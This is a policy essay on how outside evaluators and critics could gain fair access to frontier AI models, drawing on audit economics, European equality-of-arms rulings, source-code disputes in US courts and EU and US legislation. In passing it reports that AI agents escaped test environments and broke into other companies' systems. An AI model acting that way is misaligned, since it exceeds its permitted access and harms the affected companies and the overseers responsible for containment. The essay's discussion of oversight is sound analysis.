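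Re-examining reports deters false ones less when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator gains g in future business from a falsely reassuring report and loses L if someone exposes it. If a second team re-examines 20% of reports and always recognises a false one, the expected loss is 0.2 × L, so the evaluator does better by reporting honestly when L is more than 5 times g. If the evidence is so ambiguous that the second team recognises only a quarter of the false reports it re-examines, the chance of exposure drops to 5%, and L has to be more than 20 times g.

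Because there are only a handful of AI developers, a second team could re-examine every important report. On the same assumptions, the chance of exposure would rise to 25%, so L would have to be only 4 times g. But the second team would need access as good as the first team's, and it would take up scarce experts' time.

Paying for accuracy transfers less well to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, auditors' pay could depend on how well their reports matched a physical measurement. If an AI evaluator were paid for matching a second evaluator's judgment, it would have a reason to guess the conventional view and leave out an unusual concern.

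Random assignment needs a pool of qualified people. In Gujarat more audit firms volunteered than the scheme could use, and in Italy about 22,000 accountants joined the list. Suppose only five organisations can assess a frontier model, two of them do business with the developer, and a third has staff with close friends there. If conflicts of interest rule out all three, the draw is between the remaining two. Even so, the developer can no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract, though it can still offer the evaluator's staff jobs.

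Having few evaluators could make each one more careful, because a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose from a bad mistake. Duflo and colleagues partly accept this argument, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without regulators.

The biggest difference may be legal power. A Gujarati plant under the new rules couldn't reject the auditor it was assigned, and one that submitted no audit risked closure. The auditors also took their own samples, while METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied. An AI company that has only volunteered for evaluation can turn down an evaluator or withhold data.

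Even in Gujarat, about 30% of plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a typical year. Some said the rules didn't apply to them, and others risked a penalty. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit audits under the old rules. The new rules made audits more honest but did not significantly increase the share of plants that submitted one.

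## Should critics and opponents have the same AI access as the party they challenge?

An AI company's figures are harder for outsiders to check than a Gujarati factory's, because the company controls both the model and the records. Courts face the same problem when one side in a dispute holds the evidence. European human rights law deals with it through a rule called equality of arms, which requires less than full equality between the two sides.

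### What equality of arms requires

In the 1980s a Dutch company, Dombo Beheer, sued its bank for breaking an oral promise to extend its credit. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had attended the meeting where the bank supposedly made this promise. Dutch law did not then let a party testify in its own case. The court treated the director as if he were the company and refused to hear him. It heard the branch manager, who was only an employee of the bank, and Dombo lost.

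In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by five votes to four that it was unfair to bar Dombo's witness from testifying when its opponent's witness could. The court held that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without being at a "substantial disadvantage" to its opponent. The judges awarded no damages because they couldn't say whether Dombo would have won if both witnesses had testified.

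Judge Martens, one of the four dissenters, thought equality could only be formal. Both sides had been free to submit documents and call witnesses, and he thought the rule did not entitle them to equal chances of success. Under his reasoning, a researcher who can test the public Claude Fable on the same terms as everyone else may have no valid complaint, even though Anthropic's staff can test Claude Mythos and the researcher can't. That difference in access would matter under the majority's reasoning.

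An earlier case concerned Helmut Bönisch, who ran a meat-smoking firm in Vienna. In 1976 Austria's food control institute reported that two samples of his meat contained 2.7 and 3.0 parts per billion of benzopyrene, a carcinogen, above the limit of 1. A veterinary university tested samples from the same pieces of meat and found 0.75 and 0.12.

The institute's director had written the report that led to the prosecution, and the trial court then appointed him as its neutral expert. That role let him attend the whole hearing and question witnesses. The university's expert appeared as an ordinary witness, took questions from both the judge and the director, and then had to return to the public gallery. The court believed the director and convicted Bönisch.

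In *Bönisch v. Austria* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of equality of arms. Although Bönisch had his own samples and laboratory results, he was at a disadvantage because the director, one of his accusers, had the status of a neutral expert. The director was entitled to testify, but the trial court should have treated him and Bönisch's expert equally. An AI company would create a similar imbalance if it let the staff who made a safety claim decide whether a critic's test of that claim was sound.

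Equality of arms does not require identical resources. In *Steel and Morris v UK* (2005), the British authorities had refused legal aid to two people whom McDonald's had sued for libel. The European Court of Human Rights found that this contributed to an "unacceptable inequality of arms". But a summary of the case, *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom*, explains that the state only had to keep either side from being at a substantial disadvantage and did not have to make them totally equal.

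Equality of arms binds courts and governments, so it gives nobody a right to use Mythos. It is still a useful standard for a company or regulator that wants to treat critics fairly.

### Source code in New Jersey

American courts have had to decide how much defendants may learn about software used against them. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use TrueAllele against Corey Pickett. The program calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Pickett's lawyers asked to examine its source code, but the trial court refused, treating the code as a trade secret, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

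An appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and let an independent expert examine the code before the hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible. The Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting access, describes the ruling in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021).

The prosecution had relied on seven published studies of TrueAllele's accuracy. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of them and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Pickett's lawyers also pointed to FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. An audit of FST's code had found that the program ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely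 to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from FST's documentation, and the auditors saw the code only because a court had ordered its release in an earlier case. The audit shows that a description of a program can leave out something important, though it doesn't prove that TrueAllele has an error.

The appeals court did not give defendants an automatic right to source code. Under its test, as summarised in *State v. Tybear Miles*, if the state shows a good reason for secrecy, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for the material. The court also wanted a protective order limiting who could see the material and how they could use it. Possible penalties for breaking the order included loss of a professional licence and prosecution for contempt, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*.

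Pickett's victory was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order its release in 21. In one of these, a California court decided in 2015 that the defence could learn enough from patents, articles and existing studies.

Facial recognition raises a slightly different problem, because police often use it to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) describes a 2019 robbery in West New York, New Jersey, in which a gunman stole $8,950 from a shop. An employee could describe him only as a Hispanic man in a black hat. Police sent camera images for facial recognition analysis. The analysis produced a picture of Francisco Arteaga, which police used to identify and charge him.

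In *State v. Arteaga*, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) reversed a trial judge's refusal to make the state hand over information about facial recognition technology. In January 2025 the court applied the same ruling to another defendant, Tybear Miles (New Jersey Appellate Division, 2025). The state's highest court then narrowed the ruling, unanimously requiring police to disclose their use of facial recognition but not proprietary information such as the source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*.

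Pickett needed to challenge a calculation that prosecutors wanted to put before a jury, while someone in Arteaga's position needs to know whether the software picked out a lookalike. The original camera image and a list of other possible matches might help with that more than the source code would, so the two sides may not need to fight over the code, which is what the developer most wants to keep secret.

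### Seven advantages of the party with the evidence

Cen and colleagues describe how a company can demand that people who bring AI cases justify their request for evidence, even when the company holds the evidence they need to justify it. Cen and colleagues also list seven things the company usually has more of than the people bringing the case.

| The company's advantage | What an outsider could use it for |
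|---|---|
| Model | Trying different inputs to see what the model does |
| Data | Learning what went into training and testing |
| Documentation | Understanding why staff made particular choices |
| Logs | Seeing how the model behaved with real users |
| Expertise | Asking for the right material and spotting weak answers |
| Computing power | Running enough tests |
| Infrastructure | Using the company's tools instead of building new ones |

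The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles to train AI models without permission. The newspaper could show that a model reproduced passages from its articles, but OpenAI held the training data.

OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which lawyers for the Times and other newspapers could search that data. After the Times had spent more than 150 hours on the work, all the newspapers' programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which OpenAI said was unreasonable.

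The dispute seems to have ended in a compromise in which OpenAI would search its data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This puts more of the work on the company that understands the data, but the search can miss paraphrases and copies on other websites. The newspapers had access to the data throughout the dispute but lacked a reliable way to use it.

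Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for such disputes. A judge would first check that the claimant can't prove the claim now, but could with the same access as the company. The judge would then compare the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. Finally, the company could offer a safer alternative that works equally well.

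Suppose the baseline is permission to query a model, which has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, for a ratio of 5. A request to search the training data has a benefit of 18 and a risk of 3, so it passes with a ratio of 6. A request for a copy of the model has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 20, so it fails with a ratio of 1.

Cen and colleagues measure the benefit of access by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. This measure is weak because a frontier model is so expensive to reproduce that a copy would count as very beneficial even if it did nothing to settle the dispute. A judge would do better to ask how much the access would help answer the disputed question.

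The researcher who doubts Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5.1 has no lawsuit, but the claim could serve as the baseline for access instead. The researcher would need to query Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, and to see the tests Anthropic used. But a company could avoid giving access by making fewer claims, so this approach would work best where the law requires companies to publish safety findings.

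### How much access does an evaluator need?

Access parity means giving outsiders nearly the same model access as the developer's own staff. The main argument for it is that people need comparable evidence to check a conclusion. If staff decided that a model was honest after studying its internal activity, someone who can only send it prompts can't properly check that conclusion. Outsiders may also need the strongest models as research tools, or they will fall behind staff who already use them.

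Evaluators can have far less access than the company they evaluate, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

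More access can benefit the developer too. Charnock and colleagues argue that it helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss, and that more time lets them rerun tests that may have raised a false alarm. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access so that companies and evaluators could describe an evaluator's access more precisely.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
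|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Sending prompts and reading answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Substantial | A large increase in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings, and the ability to retrain it | Comprehensive | A dramatic increase in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

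Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They treat time separately, since some evaluators get no access before release and others get more than 20 working days. An evaluator with AL3 access for two days could easily learn less than one with AL1 access for a month.

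Even AL3 may not give critics parity with the company, because the company's staff may have spent a year with the model and can ask the people who built it. Embedded evaluators come closer, although Anthropic can still redact what they write.

### Trading access for data and computing power

If a company won't open up its model, an evaluator may be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each probe could access, how many queries it got and the probe's size. Combinations that worked equally well showed how much of one resource could replace a given amount of another.

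One of Goyal and colleagues' three tasks was to measure unfairness as a gap between two groups of people. For a model that recommends job applicants, the gap is the difference between the groups' average chances of a recommendation. The researchers built 1,650 small models with different gaps and trained the probes on 1,155 of them. The probes used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Some had access only to a model's final predictions, and others also had access to its internal activity. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

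As a simplified example of such a trade, suppose a language model outputs yes for 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, and its answer for any one applicant is partly random. An AL1 auditor, who sees only the yes or no answers, needs about 4,900 applicants from each group to measure the 10-point gap with a typical error of 1 point. An AL2 auditor can see the probability of a yes for each applicant, which is less noisy than a single answer. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, this auditor needs only about 800 applicants from each. A company that wanted to keep the probabilities secret could therefore offer about six times as many queries instead.

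Allowing more queries is a much weaker substitute for deeper access when the auditor can't trust the company. In another task, the probes had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response or swapped in its response to a different input, and access to the model's internal activity was decisive. If all of an auditor's answers come through a dishonest company, asking more questions may only produce more false answers. A company whose honesty is in doubt shouldn't be able to avoid giving deeper access by offering more queries.

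The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer of the model improved the probes greatly, but access to more added little. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access didn't always help, but using a larger probe did.

The first two tasks used small models trained for the experiment, so the exchange rates may not apply to frontier models. A better auditing method might also get more out of the same resources. Finding the exchange rate for Mythos would require full access to the model, and Anthropic currently decides who gets that access.

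### Would wider access help thieves?

The main objection to parity is that every new user is another person who could steal, leak or misuse a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine this risk for the think tank RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. Part of it looks like this:

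| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internal data | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

Overall, Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access, and queries and test results as the least dangerous. This is useful for the researcher who wants to test Mythos, whose project mainly needs queries and test results. But the ratings are rough expert judgments, some of the threats are hypothetical, and a "high" rating doesn't mean an attack is likely.

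Models shared with outside researchers can leak. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Researchers who can only send queries to a model on a company's computers can't leak it this way because they have no copy.

Employees can also steal. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. The risk from admitting outsiders should therefore be compared with the risk the company already accepts from employees. Suppose 1,000 employees can use a model and the company admits 20 outsiders. If each outsider is as likely as an employee to leak it, the total risk rises by about 2%. If each is five times as likely, it rises by 10%.

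Security measures can reduce the added risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions like expiring accounts and reading rooms, and Hurel and colleagues recommend logs of each session and secure systems from which evaluators can't export files. A protective order has an advantage over all of these, because a court can punish someone who breaks it, including by jailing them for contempt. A company can write similar restrictions into a contract, but it can't impose those penalties.

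Supervision also gives the company power over the evaluator's work. The newspapers suing OpenAI lost their search results on machines that OpenAI had provided. An evaluator in a secure room should at least be able to store its programs and results somewhere the company can't delete them, even if the company checks them for secrets first.

### When equal access is the wrong goal

A criminal who wants Mythos to write malware shouldn't get the same access as Anthropic's staff, but someone else can still test the criminal's factual claims. In Pickett's case, the court let an independent expert examine the code on the defendant's behalf. Likewise, a critic who fails a security check could name a vetted expert to run the test. A competitor with a legitimate safety question could do the same, provided the expert agreed not to pass on what they learned.

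Equal access can also be of little use to someone who can't afford to use it. Suppose the researcher gets the same access to Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor as Anthropic's staff, along with Anthropic's usual $1,000 credit. If the older model ignores a constraint in 1% of long tasks and the newer one in 0.5%, the researcher needs about 4,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5 a run, those 9,400 runs would cost about $47,000. With only $1,000, the researcher would be at a substantial disadvantage, even though they, like the defendants in the McDonald's case, don't need to match the other side's budget.

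Skill is harder to supply than money. An evaluator who has never studied a model's internal activity may not benefit from AL3 access and may misread the extra data. The company could lend an engineer to help, but the evaluator would then depend on the company to explain evidence about its own model.

Parity also sets no minimum standard. If a company never tests whether its model can deceive people, its critics can have the same evidence as its staff and still have none. Evaluators therefore need enough access to answer that question, whether or not the company has tried to.

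## Who else could decide, and how do the arrangements compare?

Regulators could decide how much access a company's critics need, instead of leaving the decision to the company alone. In the European Union, they already do this for the largest online services, which have included ChatGPT since August 2026.

### When a regulator vets the researcher

The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the law has no category for AI services.

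Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains them in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers who want data that is already public, such as posts, apply to the platform itself. Those who want internal data need approval from the regulator in the country where the platform is based.

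Approval rates vary widely when platforms decide. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The two platforms may have had different applicants, but some platforms also demand information the law doesn't require. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* describes platforms stalling requests.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for access to internal data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of relevant commercial interests, and disclose their funding. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives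 a reason and a new date.

The regulator also decides how the researcher will see the data. The platform can suggest a method but can't impose one. If the regulator requires a secure computing environment, the operator must show that it provides enough computing power for the project.

The platform then has 15 days to object. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be (p and H in the first section's model), and how far the precautions reduce it. The platform no longer has the final say on p and H. Commercial considerations may justify extra precautions but not an automatic refusal.

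The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and the mediator can't force it to change its decision. The platform can also go to court.

A fully contested request could take about 33 weeks, or more than seven months, even if everyone meets the deadlines. The first decision can take 16 weeks, the objection and ruling about four, and the mediation 13. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to a timeline that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

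Early results were poor. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot where participants discussed in detail how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, as the team recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure.

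By 20 May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had received no data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The system was less than seven months old, and many requests were probably still under review. On 19 May, officials had met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

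A regulator may refuse too many applicants, because the public would blame it for a leak of personal data, while few people would notice a study that never happened. But it probably wouldn't single out critics.

Article 40 wouldn't help the researcher who wants to test Claude Mythos. Claude wasn't on the list in October, and the law gives researchers access to data but no clear right to run new experiments on a model. It could still be useful for studying ChatGPT, because researchers can ask for the results of tests a company ran on new features before launch.

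### When the regulator tests the model itself

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission direct powers over general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline.

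The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

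A critic can't apply to use these powers. The Act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a risk, and a researcher could try to convince the panel to send an alert. But the researcher would need evidence, which is hard to get without access.

### Rules for evaluators whom companies still choose

Several proposals would let companies keep choosing their evaluators but limit how they could use that choice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

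The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The Forum has also set conditions for embedded evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from guidance that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. The rule bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

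Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, similar to how American law restricts financial auditors. The ban might not apply to Accenture, because its consulting business depends on selling Claude projects to its own clients, not on selling advice to Anthropic.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed contract terms. Embedded evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

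If the company left a serious problem unresolved, the evaluators would take it to an oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If that failed, Charnock and colleagues would eventually let them go to a government body. The company would also have to publish its plan for acting on the evaluators' recommendations.

These terms would prevent most of the problems with OpenAI's 2025 contracts. However, a company could agree to all of them and still choose the evaluator it expected to be easiest on it, or decline to renew the contract of a stricter one. A company worried about what evaluators will find can also refuse to sign.

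### Licensed evaluators and the bills in Congress

A law can make evaluation compulsory. Illinois has passed one that requires large AI developers to have an outside audit every year starting in 2028. Under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will approve evaluators, but developers don't have to use them.

The leading proposal in Congress would create licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposed them in June 2026. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

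A new bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require any developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety rules.

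The bill would require the company to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. The company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version. It could redact on listed grounds, such as trade secrets and national security, and would have to describe and justify its redactions. Only the US attorney general, participating state attorneys general and the official who licenses IVOs could start a formal challenge to a redaction, which excludes the IVO itself and outside researchers.

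The developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a similar arrangement failed before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had designated certain rating agencies, but banks chose and paid the agency that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A licence shows that an evaluator met a minimum standard, but it doesn't stop evaluators from competing to be lenient.

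Supporters see competition between evaluators as a strength. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argues that evaluators can improve their methods while the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves unreliable. But a lenient evaluator may go years without a catastrophe that exposes it. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This could help small evaluators afford to enter the market, but it would remove a reason to be careful.

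OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It may expect to do well in a fair audit, prefer a bill that lets it choose the auditor, or prefer one federal law to many state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law as one target of the bill's limits on state regulation.

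The bill would also change how the government could block a dangerous model. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order, but would have to state the basis for it and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer demanded a quick hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department banned foreign access to Fable 5 in June. The bill wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar ban, because its limits apply to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, and the department used export-control law.

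Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would make it easier for a small, critical group to become an evaluator, but also for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to have a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her October proposal was a set of principles, not a bill. There is a good argument for government testing when the work involves secrets. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that public bodies should develop tests that require classified information or a high degree of independence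 from AI companies. They warn that government development is expensive and does little to help private evaluators develop.

### A common fund that picks the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers should no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Developers would instead pay compulsory fees into a fund, much as drug companies pay for the US drug regulator's reviews. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, the methods and the access they needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms and followed recusal rules would choose among the bids. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills for the job, but couldn't pick a replacement.

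The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. It would keep a reserve for repeating important tests, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto a repeat. An arbitrator would settle disputes about evaluators' access, and a panel of other evaluators would handle disputes about findings.

The fees need to be compulsory. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, gets its money from a trust that started with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the trust will run out if the company stops adding to it.

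A committee that compares bids can match an evaluator's skills to the job, but it can also have favourites. Random assignment, which was part of the successful Gujarat experiment, would prevent favouritism, but it might assign a cybersecurity evaluation to biologists. The committee could therefore first decide which evaluators are qualified and then choose one at random.

Most of the institutions in this plan don't exist yet, and some of the people proposing it have a stake in it. Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury, for example, belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and the company Humane Intelligence, which could benefit if the law required more evaluation. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but lawmakers should ask organisations without such a stake how much evaluation is worth paying for.

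### What a company could do without a new institution

A company could start by disclosing how many researchers applied, how many it refused and why. Platforms already report to the EU how many data requests they receive and approve, and outsiders can use these figures to spot differences like the one between X and TikTok. Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't help a researcher whom the company has already refused.

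The company could also adopt recusal rules for its staff. An internal firewall would go further by giving decisions about access to a separate team with its own budget. The product and publicity teams couldn't discuss applications with this access team, which could assess the research plan and the security check without seeing what the applicant had written about the company. However, the access team's jobs and the value of its members' shares would still depend on the company's success.

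| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets access | Who controls publication | Who hears appeals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | A regulator vets researchers who apply | The researcher's funders | The regulator | The researcher | The regulator, then the courts | Slow |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | EU courts | Critics can't apply |
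| Embedded evaluators on standard terms | The company | The company or donors | The contract | The evaluator, except for narrow redactions | The company's oversight body | The company can refuse to sign or renew |
| Licensed IVOs (FRONTIER Act) | The company, from licensed IVOs | The company | The law, with the company's security rules | The company publishes, with redactions on listed grounds | The Commerce Department, on redactions | The company can choose a lenient IVO |
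| Pooled fund | The fund's committee, possibly by lot | All developers | The evaluator's plan, checked by an oversight body | The evaluator, with confidential details kept from the public | An arbitrator or a panel of evaluators | Mostly not built yet |
| Internal firewall with recusal | A separate company team | The researcher or the company | The company | Depends on the access terms | Nobody outside, unless the company adds a reviewer | Everyone has the same employer |

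### Two gatekeepers instead of one

An applicant could also go to two gatekeepers, such as the company and a regulator. Suppose each refuses 20% of good applicants and admits 5% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If both must agree, a good applicant gets in 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and is wrongly refused the other 36%. A bad applicant gets in 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If approval from either is enough, a good applicant fails only when both refuse, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A bad applicant has two chances and gets in 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

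| Rule | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 20% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either is enough | 4% | 9.75% |

Whether an applicant should need approval from either of two gatekeepers or from both depends on how much damage a bad applicant could do. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants are good and 10 are bad. Compared with a single gatekeeper, letting either one approve an applicant admits about 14 more good applicants and about 0.5 more bad ones. This is worth it unless admitting one bad applicant does more harm than wrongly refusing about 30 good ones, in which case it's better to require both to agree. A system could sensibly let either gatekeeper approve ordinary queries but require both to approve access to a version of the model without safeguards.

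Under the White House's reported policy on new partners for Project Glasswing, Anthropic and the government could each keep a security firm out. Requiring both to agree reduces the risk of admitting a malicious user, but it also means that either one could reject a good applicant.

These calculations don't hold if the gatekeepers share an interest. Suppose the company wrongly refuses 20 of every 100 good applicants, and 15 of those 20 are its critics. The second gatekeeper might refuse the same 15 if its staff hope to work for the company. When either approval is enough, the system would then wrongly refuse about 15% of good applicants instead of 4%, even if the two gatekeepers make their other mistakes independently. Nearly all of those wrongly refused would be critics, whom the second gatekeeper was supposed to protect.

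The gatekeepers can also make the same mistakes without sharing a motive. If the regulator relies on the company's assessment of a security risk, the regulator will repeat any error in that assessment. If both accept the same forged university letter, a rule requiring both to agree could admit up to 5% of bad applicants, 20 times the calculated share. A second gatekeeper therefore needs its own information and its own source of income.

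### One application, three routes

The researcher from the first section wants to compare Claude Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor. Here is how the application might go under three arrangements.

Suppose first that Anthropic sets up a firewalled team and promises to answer access requests within 20 working days. The team refuses one researcher, explaining in writing that the researcher's university can't keep the model's outputs secure. The researcher offers to work at Anthropic's offices instead. An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic has appointed for a fixed term and promised to obey, has ten working days to decide whether the stated reason still applies. It doesn't, so the researcher gets access about six weeks after applying. This is quick, but Anthropic could abolish the scheme after an embarrassing result.

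Suppose a law like Article 40 covered tests of AI models. The researcher applies to a regulator, which approves the project after 16 weeks. Anthropic objects on security grounds and proposes on-site access. The regulator accepts the proposal about four weeks later, so the researcher starts work 20 weeks after applying. If the regulator had rejected the proposal, mediation could have lasted until week 33. If it had refused the project at the start, it would have given the researcher reasons, but the mediation procedure is only for platforms, so the researcher would have had to reapply or go to court. Anthropic can't abolish this system, but it may well have replaced Mythos 5.1 before the test begins. The law would need to make the company keep the old version available, or let the researcher test its successor.

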